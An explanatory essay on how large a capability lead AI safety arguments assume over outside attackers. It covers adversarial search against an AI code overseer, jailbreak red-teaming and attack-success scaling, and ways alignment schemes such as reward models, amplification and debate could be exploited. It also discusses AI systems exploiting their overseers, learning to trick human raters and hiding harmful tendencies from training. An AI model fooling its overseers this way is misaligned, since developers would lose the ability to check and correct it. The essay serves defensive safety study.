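# How large a capability lead AI safety arguments must assume over outside attackers

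## What does it mean for a safety argument to assume a lead?

A safety argument is a case, based on stated assumptions and evidence, that an AI system will not cause serious harm. Some of these arguments hold only while nobody outside the project can find the inputs, software flaws or manipulations that would make the system fail, so the project has to stay ahead of attackers by some margin for some time. Safety arguments often leave both the margin and the time unstated.

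Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent write changes to its control software, and a separate AI model, the overseer, reads each change and approves or blocks it. The overseer is right as often as a senior engineer on the changes that the agent and the engineers normally produce. But certain odd arrangements of comments and variable names make it approve anything. Nobody writes such code by chance, but someone who can submit thousands of trial changes to a copy of the overseer, keep the ones that raise its approval score and vary those again will probably find one eventually.

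The company's record stays clean until somebody has both the means and a reason to run this search, and the overseer program does not change when that happens.

Developers already use language models as judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that strong ones can agree well with human raters on ordinary material yet fail under deliberate manipulation. The starkest example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays far above human level. The attacker won nearly every game without playing Go well, by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it unaided.

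Two years later Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Training against a known attack largely stopped that attack, but newly trained attackers still beat all three defended programs. Go should favour the defender because there are few legal moves and the programs are so strong, which makes the result more worrying for an overseer that has to read arbitrary code. KataGo lost despite being stronger in ordinary play, because winning depended on skill at finding its mistakes. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that builders must do a lot of work beyond making a system useful to keep it secure among more powerful optimisers.

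### Where the assumption enters

A safety case is the formal version of a safety argument. The technique comes from safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes a growing body of work on applying it to advanced AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which calls for a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". AISI explains that in practice this requires a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The environment includes attackers, who can improve while the system stays the same.

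Some safety cases barely depend on attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes an "inability" case from a "red teamed" one. In an inability case, the developer argues that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm. If that is true, the attackers' skill matters little. In a red-teamed case, the developer concedes that the system has the capability and relies on safeguards that a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) has tried to get past.

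A safety argument assumes a lead when it infers that outsiders will not break a system because the red team could not. That inference holds only if no outsider searches much better than the testers did, for as long as the system is in use. Shah and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that a bad actor might put in much more effort than the testers, so they give the red team compensating advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with the safeguards loosened. AISI similarly counts a failed attack as evidence only if there is good reason to think the red team was capable and well motivated. These measures build in a margin over today's outsiders, but they do less about outsiders who have better tools a year later, unless the testing continues and the testers get those tools too.

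A developer who could prove that no successful attack exists would need no lead. No such proof is available for the machine-learning methods in wide use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) contrasts these methods with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove security under stated conditions. Defences for AI systems tend to be empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, and a new discovery by attackers may defeat them.

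### Attackers, misaligned models and accidents

An outside attacker is a person, group, state or AI system outside the project that tries to make the project's AI system fail or misbehave. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI is, and in a mistake there is no adversary. A further category, structural risks, covers cases where no single agent is at fault. "Outside attacker" is somewhat broader than their "misuse" category. For example, it includes someone who has no access to the electricity company's systems but plants text in a public code library, knowing that the company's agent copies from it.

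The overseer's flaw could do damage in any of these ways, but different evidence bears on each. If an engineer triggers the flaw by accident, chance determines how often that happens, and ten years of uneventful use is good evidence that it happens rarely. The same ten years provide very little evidence of safety against an outside attacker, who will deliberately choose an input that triggers the flaw.

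The agent itself might also be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend, and it might learn to write code that gets past the overseer. A ten-year lead over every outsider would not slow it down, because it already works inside the company and sees the overseer's verdicts every day.

Real cases can combine these. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A misaligned AI that belongs to another firm is also an outside attacker from the electricity company's point of view.

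### Three things called a lead

When people say that a project is "ahead", they may be talking about ability, about time or about access.

A capability gap is the difference in ability between attacker and defender at one moment, measured for example by test scores. A lag is the time it takes someone else to reach a level of capability after the leader does. An advantage in access depends on who holds the weights, who can query the system and see its answers, and who knows how its defences work.

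Access depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, so the developer can watch for suspicious queries and cut people off. NIST grades attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge but may be able to send queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. The attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained were grey-box, because they could run KataGo's network on any position they liked but could not read its weights. NIST treats white-box testing as the way to check a system against the worst case, and includes adaptive attacks in it, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat.

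An invented example shows how much the three can differ. The overseer's supplier, Norwood, faces a single group of attackers, and both sides are scored out of 100 on their skill at finding flaws in AI models.

Norwood scores 80 and the attackers 50, a gap of 30 points. The attackers are gaining 15 points a month, so their lag, the time they need to reach Norwood's present level, is two months. In a slower field, with Norwood at 55 and the attackers at 50 and gaining half a point a month, the gap is only five points but the lag is ten months.

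Now suppose Norwood is a full year ahead and publishes the overseer's weights so that customers can run the program on their own machines. Suppose also that this flaw takes a score of only 40 to find. The attackers passed 40 long ago, so they can start immediately, and Norwood's gap and lag don't help.

Norwood could also be the weaker side, at 60 against the attackers' 90, but keep the overseer on an isolated machine that answers no outside queries, with only four employees who know what it checks. Its only advantage would then be access. That may be enough for a long time, but Norwood could lose this advantage if one of the four loses a laptop.

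Losing one kind of lead can also erode another. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, lets an attacker who can only query a model acquire some of its abilities. Attackers can also train a substitute model, search it for flaws with full access, and then try what they find on the real target. NIST describes this method, which means that keeping a model closed gives less protection than it seems to. A stolen training recipe is harder to turn into capability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recipe has value only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, though the thief may sell it to someone who has all three.

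### The available lead and the required lead

The electricity company needs to know its available lead, which is the time until outside attackers can break the safety scheme, whether they are held off by a lack of ability, time, access or some mixture of these. Attacks usually work only some of the time, so "break" also needs a definition. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted goals for which an attacker gets the target system to misbehave within a set number of tries. For an overseer that guards a power grid, even a very low rate may count as broken.

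The required lead is the available lead that a safety argument needs in order to hold with a stated probability. Suppose the company must rely on this overseer for eight months, until a better one is ready, and wants to be 95 per cent sure of getting through them. Its best guess is that attackers need a year, but it sees a 20 per cent chance that they succeed within eight months. The argument fails because the company can be only 80 per cent sure of getting through that period.

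Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make a comparison of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The developer's red team keeps attacking the assistant after release, and a model estimates risk from the effort the red team needs to get past the safeguards. They then simulate the appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple procedure that rewrites any forbidden question so that the assistant answers it as if it had no safeguards. Risk rises gradually, because a novice needs weeks or months of work to do serious damage. In their illustrative run, it takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold. The safety case holds because the developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

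Clymer and colleagues count their three months from when the safeguards fail, which is also when the available lead ends, so the three months are a grace period after the lead. Like an argument about the lead, theirs still compares the time available with the time needed, and it states both so that critics can dispute them. They acknowledge that the one month is arbitrary and that the model is a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone do large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.

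### Who the attackers are

The available lead depends on which attackers the scheme has to withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at the research organisation RAND use a five-step scale of attackers from an earlier RAND study. Each step describes the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Operation | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | one person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
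| Professional, opportunistic | one capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| Organised crime and insiders | ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| Leading state institutions | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | state-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| Top state priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | the few most capable states |

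RAND built the scale for the theft of AI secrets, which is a different task from searching for inputs that fool an overseer. A talented amateur might be better at the search than at the theft. The disgruntled employee doesn't count as an outside attacker, although he can give outsiders everything they lack. Still, the scale shows how much a phrase like "secure against attackers" leaves unspecified.

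A safety argument has to plan for the most dangerous attacker, not the typical one, because one successful attack is enough to break a scheme. The scheme's chance of surviving all its attackers can be no higher than its chance of surviving the most dangerous of them. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists have no hope of finding the overseer's flaw and one intelligence agency has an even chance. The overseer then has only a one in two chance of surviving, even though the average attacker's chance of success is about one in 2,000.

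The person who uses an attack may not be the one who found it, so a safety argument that assumes weak attackers must also assume that strong ones don't share their discoveries. Clymer and colleagues write their safety case around a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. But they recognise that a much larger pool of people will look for jailbreaks, many with no wish to hurt anyone, and that some will share what they find. Their red team is therefore allowed to search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web, as a novice could.

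The attacker to plan for is the most capable one with a reason to attack or to pass the attack on, because ability without motive does no harm. A foreign intelligence service may have no interest in a regional electricity company, a rival firm may want only to copy the overseer, and a criminal group may see no money in an attack. These beliefs are reasonable, but a safety argument should state them as assumptions, because a motive can appear much faster than a capability, for example after a border dispute.

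AI systems also complicate the scale because its rows are defined by people and months, and an AI agent that can search for flaws unattended can substitute for both. A hobbyist with enough copies of such an agent may belong a row or two further down the table than their budget suggests.

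## Which alignment schemes fail if an outsider can search for attacks?

An alignment scheme is a plan for training and supervising an AI system so that it does what people intend. In his 2016 post "Control and security", Paul Christiano, who has designed several such schemes, argued that controlling AI systems and securing them are basically the same problem. He added in the comments that if a gap between an AI's values and human values causes trouble, it will most likely do so in a situation that an adversary has set up.

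Taken literally, the likeness would mean that an AI system must behave well on every input an adversary can devise. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, hoped the likeness was not that close and wanted a solution that did not require this.

Christiano replied that it depends on how one models the adversary. He would be content with a system that could handle adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing resources. He pointed out that a powerful enough adversary can always break a system's physical security, and that one smarter than the defender can probably always find a computational equivalent. Ordinary security flaws bothered him because an attacker can use them without being much smarter than the defender.

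This standard requires no lead over attackers, but the defender has to keep pace as the best available AI improves.

Dai agreed that a more realistic model of the adversary sounds as if it should make the problem easier, but he could not see how. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, which would require turning "no smarter than the best AI" into a mathematical condition that the proof could use. Cryptographers do something similar when they limit an attacker's computing time, but smartness is much harder to define. The other is to find the flaws first and fix them. Dai argued that this cannot work against an adversary even slightly smarter than the defenders, because it will find flaws that they missed.

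Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour and the developer trains the system on those inputs. Dai had two objections. First, a red team's particular skills lead it to particular classes of flaw, so another AI built with the same resources but different skills might find flaws the red team missed. Second, a person has to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe. That person will be unable to recognise some catastrophes, and eventually the best AI will be able to trigger them.

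To illustrate the first objection, suppose the electricity company's overseer has 100 flaws. The red team and the attackers each have a 90 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The red team will miss about ten flaws, and the attackers will find about nine of those. The chance that they find none of the missed flaws is less than one in 10,000. If both sides always found the same flaws, the attackers would find nothing the red team had missed. Equal ability is therefore enough only if the two sides search in much the same way, and test scores don't measure how similar their searches are.

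Christiano said he had nothing close to a solution. He hoped for a procedure, which he called security amplification, that would make bad inputs harder to find with each use. He preferred to measure security by how hard bad inputs are to find rather than by how common they are. If each use made the search ten times harder, six uses would make it a million times harder. He acknowledged that the procedure could never remove flaws that the learning process itself introduces, and that there may be a limit to how robust a function a given model can learn. He also noted that the idea made no use of the assumption that the attacker isn't too powerful, which left open Dai's question about how that assumption helps.

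Another commenter doubted that outside attacks would reveal control problems in time. An AI system might fail only on inputs that outsiders could not produce, such as one that contains a certain password or one that would take an impossible amount of computation to construct. The AI itself might have the password or be able to choose when it fails. The commenter also thought Christiano was assuming that no single project would suddenly pull far ahead. If one did, its lead would keep attackers out, but outsiders would also be too weak to expose its system's flaws while the flaws were still harmless.

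### Reward models and AI overseers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train an AI assistant. People compare pairs of outputs, a second AI called a reward model learns to predict which output in each pair they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some schemes replace the reward model with a more elaborate AI overseer to judge work that is too difficult for people to judge unaided.

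An attacker on such a scheme would look for bad outputs that score well, a search the assistant's own training already performs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that the assistant's training objective includes exploiting the overseer. Reward models give high scores to gibberish even after repeated rounds of human feedback, so developers penalise the assistant for drifting too far from the way it wrote before this stage of training.

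In an online discussion of the analysis, one critic objected that ordinary training from human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model, because the assistant can change only a little before people review its new outputs and correct the reward model's scores. The reward model therefore has to be right, on average, only about the assistant's current behavior, and weaknesses in it increase the need for human feedback. The critic added that larger models seem to need less feedback, and that companies have a strong commercial reason to fix such failures early.

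A defender of the analysis partly agreed, because the assistant is the product and the reward model can be thrown away. But he thought the feedback needed might grow enormously if people had to correct most exploits one by one. He also worried that if training rewarded harmful behaviour even once, some part of the assistant might start to work against its developers, and further training might teach that part to hide instead of removing it.

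The critic's argument depends on the developer controlling the pace, because a developer can stop training, collect more feedback and start again. An outsider who sends thousands of trial changes to the electricity company's overseer will not pause while the company corrects the overseer. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the overseer works only in training or also in live use. If the company uses a reward model for three months and then deletes it, outsiders can attack it only by tampering with the feedback or the training data, whereas an overseer that approves code every day is exposed for as long as it runs.

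Some researchers doubt that anyone will find a grading rule that withstands a determined search, and conclude that developers should not build agents that optimise for a grader's verdict. This would remove the agent's own pressure to exploit the grader, but if a company still needs something to check its agent's code, outsiders could search that checker for flaws.

### Amplification of human judgement

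Christiano's own approach, iterated amplification, tries to avoid setting the AI against its overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version in which a person answers questions with an AI model's help, and the model learns to imitate their joint answers. The improved model then helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In the ideal limit, the model would answer as an enormous tree of people would, each consulting others about part of the question.

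Fooling people earns the model no reward here, because training rewards only resemblance to the answers of the person and the earlier model. Christiano argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He plans to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

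An outside attacker adds the pressure that this design leaves out. The attacker would optimise a question or a document to mislead one member of the tree in a way that the others then pass on. For example, a comment in a code file might mislead whichever copy of the model summarises that file, and every later judgement would rest on the false summary. FAR.AI's researchers describe how one bad answer could "infect" the rest of the tree. They also note that the model knows its own weaknesses, which helps it avoid asking its copies dangerous questions but also makes it well placed to exploit those weaknesses.

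Christiano hoped to achieve security amplification by splitting inputs into pieces so small that no member of the tree sees enough to be manipulated. One critic replied that the members together can carry out any computation a computer can. An attacker's input could then act as a program running across the tree, even if each member does its small job innocently.

Hubinger adds a check in which the person and an earlier model inspect each new model for signs of deception. This ensures that the inspectors are at least as strong as the answers the new model learned to imitate. But the new model may turn out stronger than those answers, and hiding deception may be easier than finding it. The check targets the threat from the model itself, and outsiders have little influence over it.

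Schemes like these also take time. Hubinger asks whether a team with a reasonable lead over other developers could use each one without losing that lead. The same delay may shrink the team's lead over attackers. If a careful training method takes six months longer than a careless one, rivals get six more months to catch up, and some of their models will reach people who want to attack.

### Debate

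In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, usually a person, decides who won. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which is meant to let the judge follow an argument about a question they could not answer alone.

Throughout their training, both debaters already optimise for the judge's verdict, which is the obvious target. An outsider probably can't control either debater, but may control the material they argue about. Suppose someone plants a forged maintenance record in the electricity company's files, and the debaters discuss whether it is safe to shut down a substation. The debater on the right side would win by exposing the forgery, but only if it can tell that the record is forged. Debate therefore protects well against tricks that at least one debater can detect. FAR.AI's researchers make the general point that such methods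 guard against deception of the human judge but not against an input that deceives both the human and the AI meant to help. To withstand an outsider, the honest debater must be about as good at spotting manipulation as the outsider's AI is at producing it.

### Human values as the final check

All of these schemes end with a person whose judgement counts as correct. Dai questioned this assumption in a 2018 post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause errors, and often behave badly in situations unlike those they were trained on. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He had previously thought of human failings as similar to software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but he now suspected that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations.

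In his first problem, the harm is accidental. An assistant that sincerely tries to help might give people power faster than they mature morally, offer them entertainment they cannot resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. If it searches for whatever its user will like most, it may in effect be searching for adversarial examples.

The second problem is deliberate manipulation by someone else's AI. Dai argues that the attacker has the easier job because success is easy to measure. An AI can learn to manipulate by checking whether the target has adopted the desired values or started to act in the attacker's interest. A defending AI would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. It could block all outside contact, even with other people, since they might be repeating what another AI told them,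 but then its user could no longer learn from anyone else.

Dai also thinks that people are easier to defend if they are certain of a simple goal, because they can tell an AI to block any message that might change it. That instruction won't work for anyone who is unsure what is right and wants to hear good arguments.

A well-aligned assistant may therefore fail to protect its user. If it does what its user wants, and somebody else's AI changes what the user wants, the assistant may end up serving the attacker. Training already creates a mild form of this pressure, because an AI that learns from human approval can learn to trick the people who give it. FAR.AI gives the example of a system that learned to look as if it were grasping an object. An outside attacker also has their own goal, can choose whom to target, and can keep trying for as long as the target keeps engaging.

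Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the analogy was weak because people can reason explicitly and often know what they don't know, so they should be able to notice when something is wrong. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short and even medium run. He said that people's intuition and reasoning check each other, which may be enough against other people most of the time, but he doubted it would be enough against a much more powerful search. He cited cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases in which humans had overcome these checks without such a search.

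Another commenter argued that if people's values can go wrong in ways nobody can ever detect, nobody can solve the problem, and if people can detect it, an AI that models them accurately can too. This argument leaves out the time people take to recognise manipulation. For example, a man might realise that a cult deceived him only after five years, when his savings are already gone.

Shah also suggested that researchers who hope to improve safety step by step, alongside capabilities, can leave this problem for later. Dai accepted the logic but wanted them at least to acknowledge that somebody will have to solve it, and Shah agreed. Shah saw AIs deliberately manipulating people as one example of what competing AI systems might do to each other, much like the risk of nuclear war. He would prefer to avoid that situation, though he admitted that doing so seemed very hard.

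Leaving the problem to later systems is reasonable if AI that can defend people's judgement is ready before outsiders have AI that can subvert it, which assumes a lead. If Dai is right that persuasion is easier to train than protection, the AI that subverts judgement will naturally come first. Some plans would first build an expert AI researcher and have it solve alignment, partly because research is a narrower task than everything a general AI would do and so offers less to attack. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports using AI for safety research but rejects the hope that an AI scientist will arrive and solve all the problems.

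### Why an exploitable overseer is worse than an exploitable assistant

FAR.AI's researchers separate the main system, which acts in the world, from the helpers that train or check it, and they worry most about flaws in the helpers. An aligned main system with an exploitable flaw is not necessarily dangerous, because fixing the flaw would serve its goals and it may be capable enough to do so. But a flawed helper can produce a main system that doesn't share its developers' goals and so has no reason to fix such flaws.

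Their ratings of the main types of scheme cover only this threat from inside. The last two columns of the table below extend the comparison to outsiders.

| Scheme | Risk that the main system exploits its helper (FAR.AI) | How an outsider could get at the check | Need for a lead over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | High | Tampered feedback, or live inputs if the model also screens them | Low if used only in training, high if used live |
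| Advanced AI oversight, including debate | High | Documents and code that the overseer or debaters read | High in live use |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Low to medium | Tampered demonstrations | Low in training, but the finished system has no separate check |
| Amplification by imitation | Medium | Questions and documents that mislead part of the tree | High if outsiders can supply them |
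| Tools that only audit a finished model | Low to medium | Very little, unless the tool leaks | Low |

A scheme with less risk from inside isn't necessarily safer from outside attackers. Training against a reward model carries a high risk from inside even if no outsider ever learns that the reward model exists. Amplification carries less of that risk but may be more exposed to outside attackers. A developer who considers only one of these threats when choosing a scheme could easily make the other worse.

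An exploitable main system would need protection until somebody solves robustness, which may never happen. FAR.AI's researchers count robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low standard, since attackers could still cheat a system out of an extra 10 per cent in a trade. In March 2023 the researchers gave subjective estimates of a 20 per cent chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, a 45 per cent chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that it would never be solved.

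If the solution comes after powerful systems do, those systems will be easy to exploit for a period that the researchers compare to a childhood. Meanwhile, a developer could train the system on a machine with no network connection or restrict it to a short list of users. The researchers consider outsiders a challenging but solvable problem in this case. They consider the threat to the helpers harder, because a helper has to interact with the system it inspects. The developer's lead must last as long as this period. Nobody knows how long that would be, but better AI would speed up the research needed to end the period, and the money at stake would attract far more of that research.

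They find some encouragement in cryptography. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still believed secure when they wrote. Defenders had lost repeatedly for decades before they gained the advantage.

The case for self-repair is weakest if no solution exists, because the main system could not then repair itself. An aligned AI could still be tricked into acting against the people it serves, and states or misaligned AIs would have good reason to try. The researchers think safety would then have to come from strategic rather than technical remedies, namely deterrence, agreements or one system with a decisive lead.

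They also recognise that their evidence is imperfect, because most of the research they draw on concerns tiny changes to images rather than the behaviour of a powerful agent. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers fall for adversarial examples that would not fool a person, but that this doesn't by itself make them too unreliable. That is a good reply to someone worried about ordinary use, but it is less reassuring if other people choose the inputs.

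### Abstaining on doubtful inputs

Developers might not need any capability lead over attackers if their system could say "I don't know" at the right moments. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a result of this kind for an attacker who has unlimited computing power, knows everything about the trained system and can submit any inputs, not just slightly altered versions of normal ones.

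A method called Rejectron sorts inputs into two classes, such as safe and unsafe. It first learns a rule from labelled examples in the usual way. The attacker then chooses a batch of test inputs, which Rejectron sees without labels. Rejectron looks for a second rule that gives the same answers as the first on all the training examples but different answers on many of the test inputs. It declines to classify any input on which the two rules differ, and repeats the search until it finds no second rule that differs much from the first.

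The proof assumes that the true rule is among those Rejectron can search. If the learned rule were wrong about many of the inputs Rejectron still accepted, the true rule would agree with it on all the training examples but disagree on exactly those inputs, so the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also never declines a training example, so it seldom declines ordinary new inputs, which resemble the training examples.

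The guarantee has a precise size. Let n be the number of training examples, with an equal number of test inputs, and let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules. The VC dimension measures how flexible the rules are, and equals the size of the largest group of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that Rejectron misclassifies and the share of ordinary inputs that it declines are both at most

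ε = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

With a VC dimension of 10 and a 1 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, 100,000 training examples give a limit of about 5.9 per cent, and a million give about 2 per cent. In ordinary learning, where the test inputs resemble the training examples, the error falls roughly in proportion to d/n, so doubling the data halves it. Here, halving the limit takes about four times the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules no method can do substantially better. A neural network with billions of parameters has a VC dimension far greater than 10, so the formula would require an impractical number of examples.

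The method must process test inputs in batches because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to abstain without using the batch, misclassified 77 per cent of the inputs it accepted from the resulting test set. A simple version of their own method rejected most of the copies as suspicious.

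Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes for a course at MIT, present a simpler method that handles one input at a time. It abstains whenever two candidate rules that fit all the training examples disagree about the new input. If the true rule is among the candidates, the method never makes a mistake, but it may hardly ever answer. Suppose the candidate rules are intervals on a line, and every training example happened to fall outside the true interval. For any new point, there is a tiny interval that contains it and misses all the training examples, so the method abstains on every new point. This case shows that abstentions on ordinary inputs can be common, although Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that they will be rare. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by using the batch and tolerating a few errors.

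Those few errors matter to the electricity company because one approved piece of sabotage may be enough for a blackout, and a limit of 5.9 per cent on 100,000 inputs permits about 5,900 errors. The company could set the method to make fewer errors by declining more inputs. But if it allowed less than one error in total, the limit on the share of ordinary inputs declined would rise above 100 per cent and guarantee nothing. The method's guarantee holds without any capability lead over the attacker, but it protects best where harm comes from many errors rather than one.

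*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the stricter aim of making no errors at all on a sequence of inputs that an adversary chooses, while limiting abstentions. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) continues this work. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in the harshest versions of this setting, where inputs arrive one by one, even intervals on a line are impossible to learn.

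The other weak point is the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates and stays the same. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains why some assumption like this is needed: training data provide no information about an attacker's inputs unless the correct labels for those inputs are somehow related to the training labels. If the best available rule misclassifies 1 per cent of inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee keeping both errors and unnecessary abstentions below about 3.5 per cent. Spam filtering may come close to meeting the assumption. It is much less clear that "this change would help someone sabotage a power grid" belongs to any known set of simple rules, particularly when the labels come from engineers who sometimes disagree.

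When the system declines an input, the company would presumably send it to an engineer. The theorem ensures that an attacker can't get many ordinary changes declined, so normal work could continue. But the engineer would mostly be reviewing the attacker's best attempts, and would become the final check that Dai was worried about.

Marinov and Fitzgerald also present a proof, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter much weaker than the AI it screens requests for cannot reliably detect harmful requests if someone has built that AI to cooperate with the attacker.

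### Fault-tolerant alignment

FAR.AI's researchers favour assuming that the parts of a system will have flaws and limiting the harm those flaws can cause. They compare this to restricting what each program on a computer may do, instead of fixing every bug in every program. Some trusted core must still be secure, but a small core is easier to secure than a large system.

One proposal is to keep helpers separate from the main system. If an auditing tool doesn't need to provide a training signal, the main system should have no way to query it. Another is to use several helpers that work differently, such as one that tests the system's behaviour and one that examines its internal workings, so that if one is fooled, another can still detect the problem.

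This works only if the overseers fail independently. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of three independent overseers, it fools all three once in 1,000 attempts. If they learned from similar data and share the same blind spots, it could be close to once in ten. Attacks on one AI model often work on others, and an attacker can combine several tricks in one input. A second overseer of a completely different kind would protect the electricity company more than five more copies of the first.

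FAR.AI's researchers also suggest that a developer could let the main system learn from the current overseer, correct the overseer where it was fooled, then return the main system to an earlier saved version and train it again. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, instead of getting everything right the first time. If the two trained versions of the main system are very different, the first may have been exploiting a flaw in the overseer. The developer could also train the main system to imitate human work more closely, which gives it less reason to exploit flaws but limits how far it can surpass people.

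These training methods do little against outsiders, because a developer can restore an earlier version of an AI but can't undo a blackout. Limiting what each part can do helps against both threats. A toy example from the research is a driverless car with a flaw that makes it circle the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Anyone with stickers can annoy its passengers, but the flaw is tolerable as long as no sticker can make the car crash. The electricity company could similarly allow each approved change to affect only one substation and wait a day before the next. An attacker who had found the overseer's flaw would then need to use it dozens of times to black out a region, and the engineers would have a chance to notice after each use.

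## How does attack success change with the gap between attacker and defender?

If the capability gap between attacker and defender determined how often attacks succeed, a developer could estimate the danger to a system from two test scores. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this relationship. In it, language models attacked one another in more than 600 pairings.

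### A curve from 600 pairings

In each pairing, an attacker model wrote prompts meant to make a target model comply with harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open-weight models as attackers and first removed their safety training, because refusals would have hidden how well they could attack. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

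The attackers used up to four published methods that imitate human testers, and made up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. A separate model judged whether the target complied. A pairing's attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one try worked with the pairing's most successful method.

Ability was measured by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, from mathematics to law. The attackers scored between 0.15 and 0.62 out of 1. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score, even though the exam doesn't test skill at attacking AI systems. Success fell as the target's score rose, gradually up to the strongest attacker's score and steeply above it.

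Subtracting one score from the other would treat a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 as equal to a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second removes ten of every eleven mistakes. Panfilov and colleagues therefore compare logits. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

On this scale the rise from 0.20 to 0.30 counts as 0.54 and the rise from 0.89 to 0.99 as 2.50. A gap of zero means equal scores, and a negative gap means that the target is the more able of the two. For each target separately, they then fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate:

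logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

The slope k measures how strongly success responds to the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and defender are equally capable. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

The attack success curve never reaches zero, so no gap rules out a successful attack. A gap of −3.5 is roughly that between an attacker scoring 0.20 and a target scoring 0.89. At gaps below −3.5, success rates stayed at or below 20 per cent, but 20 per cent is still far too high for the overseer of a power grid.

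### Reading success rates off the curve

The strongest attacker in the study scores 0.62, which is 0.49 in logits. Its gap would be 0 against a target that also scores 0.62, and about −0.90 against a target that scores 0.80, or 1.39 in logits.

One published curve, for Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72B, has slope k = 2.05 and intercept b = 2.83. At a gap of 0, the logit of the success rate is 2.83, which gives a predicted success rate of 94 per cent. At a gap of −0.90, where the target is more capable than the attacker, the logit is 2.83 − 2.05 × 0.90, or about 0.99, and the predicted success rate is still 73 per cent.

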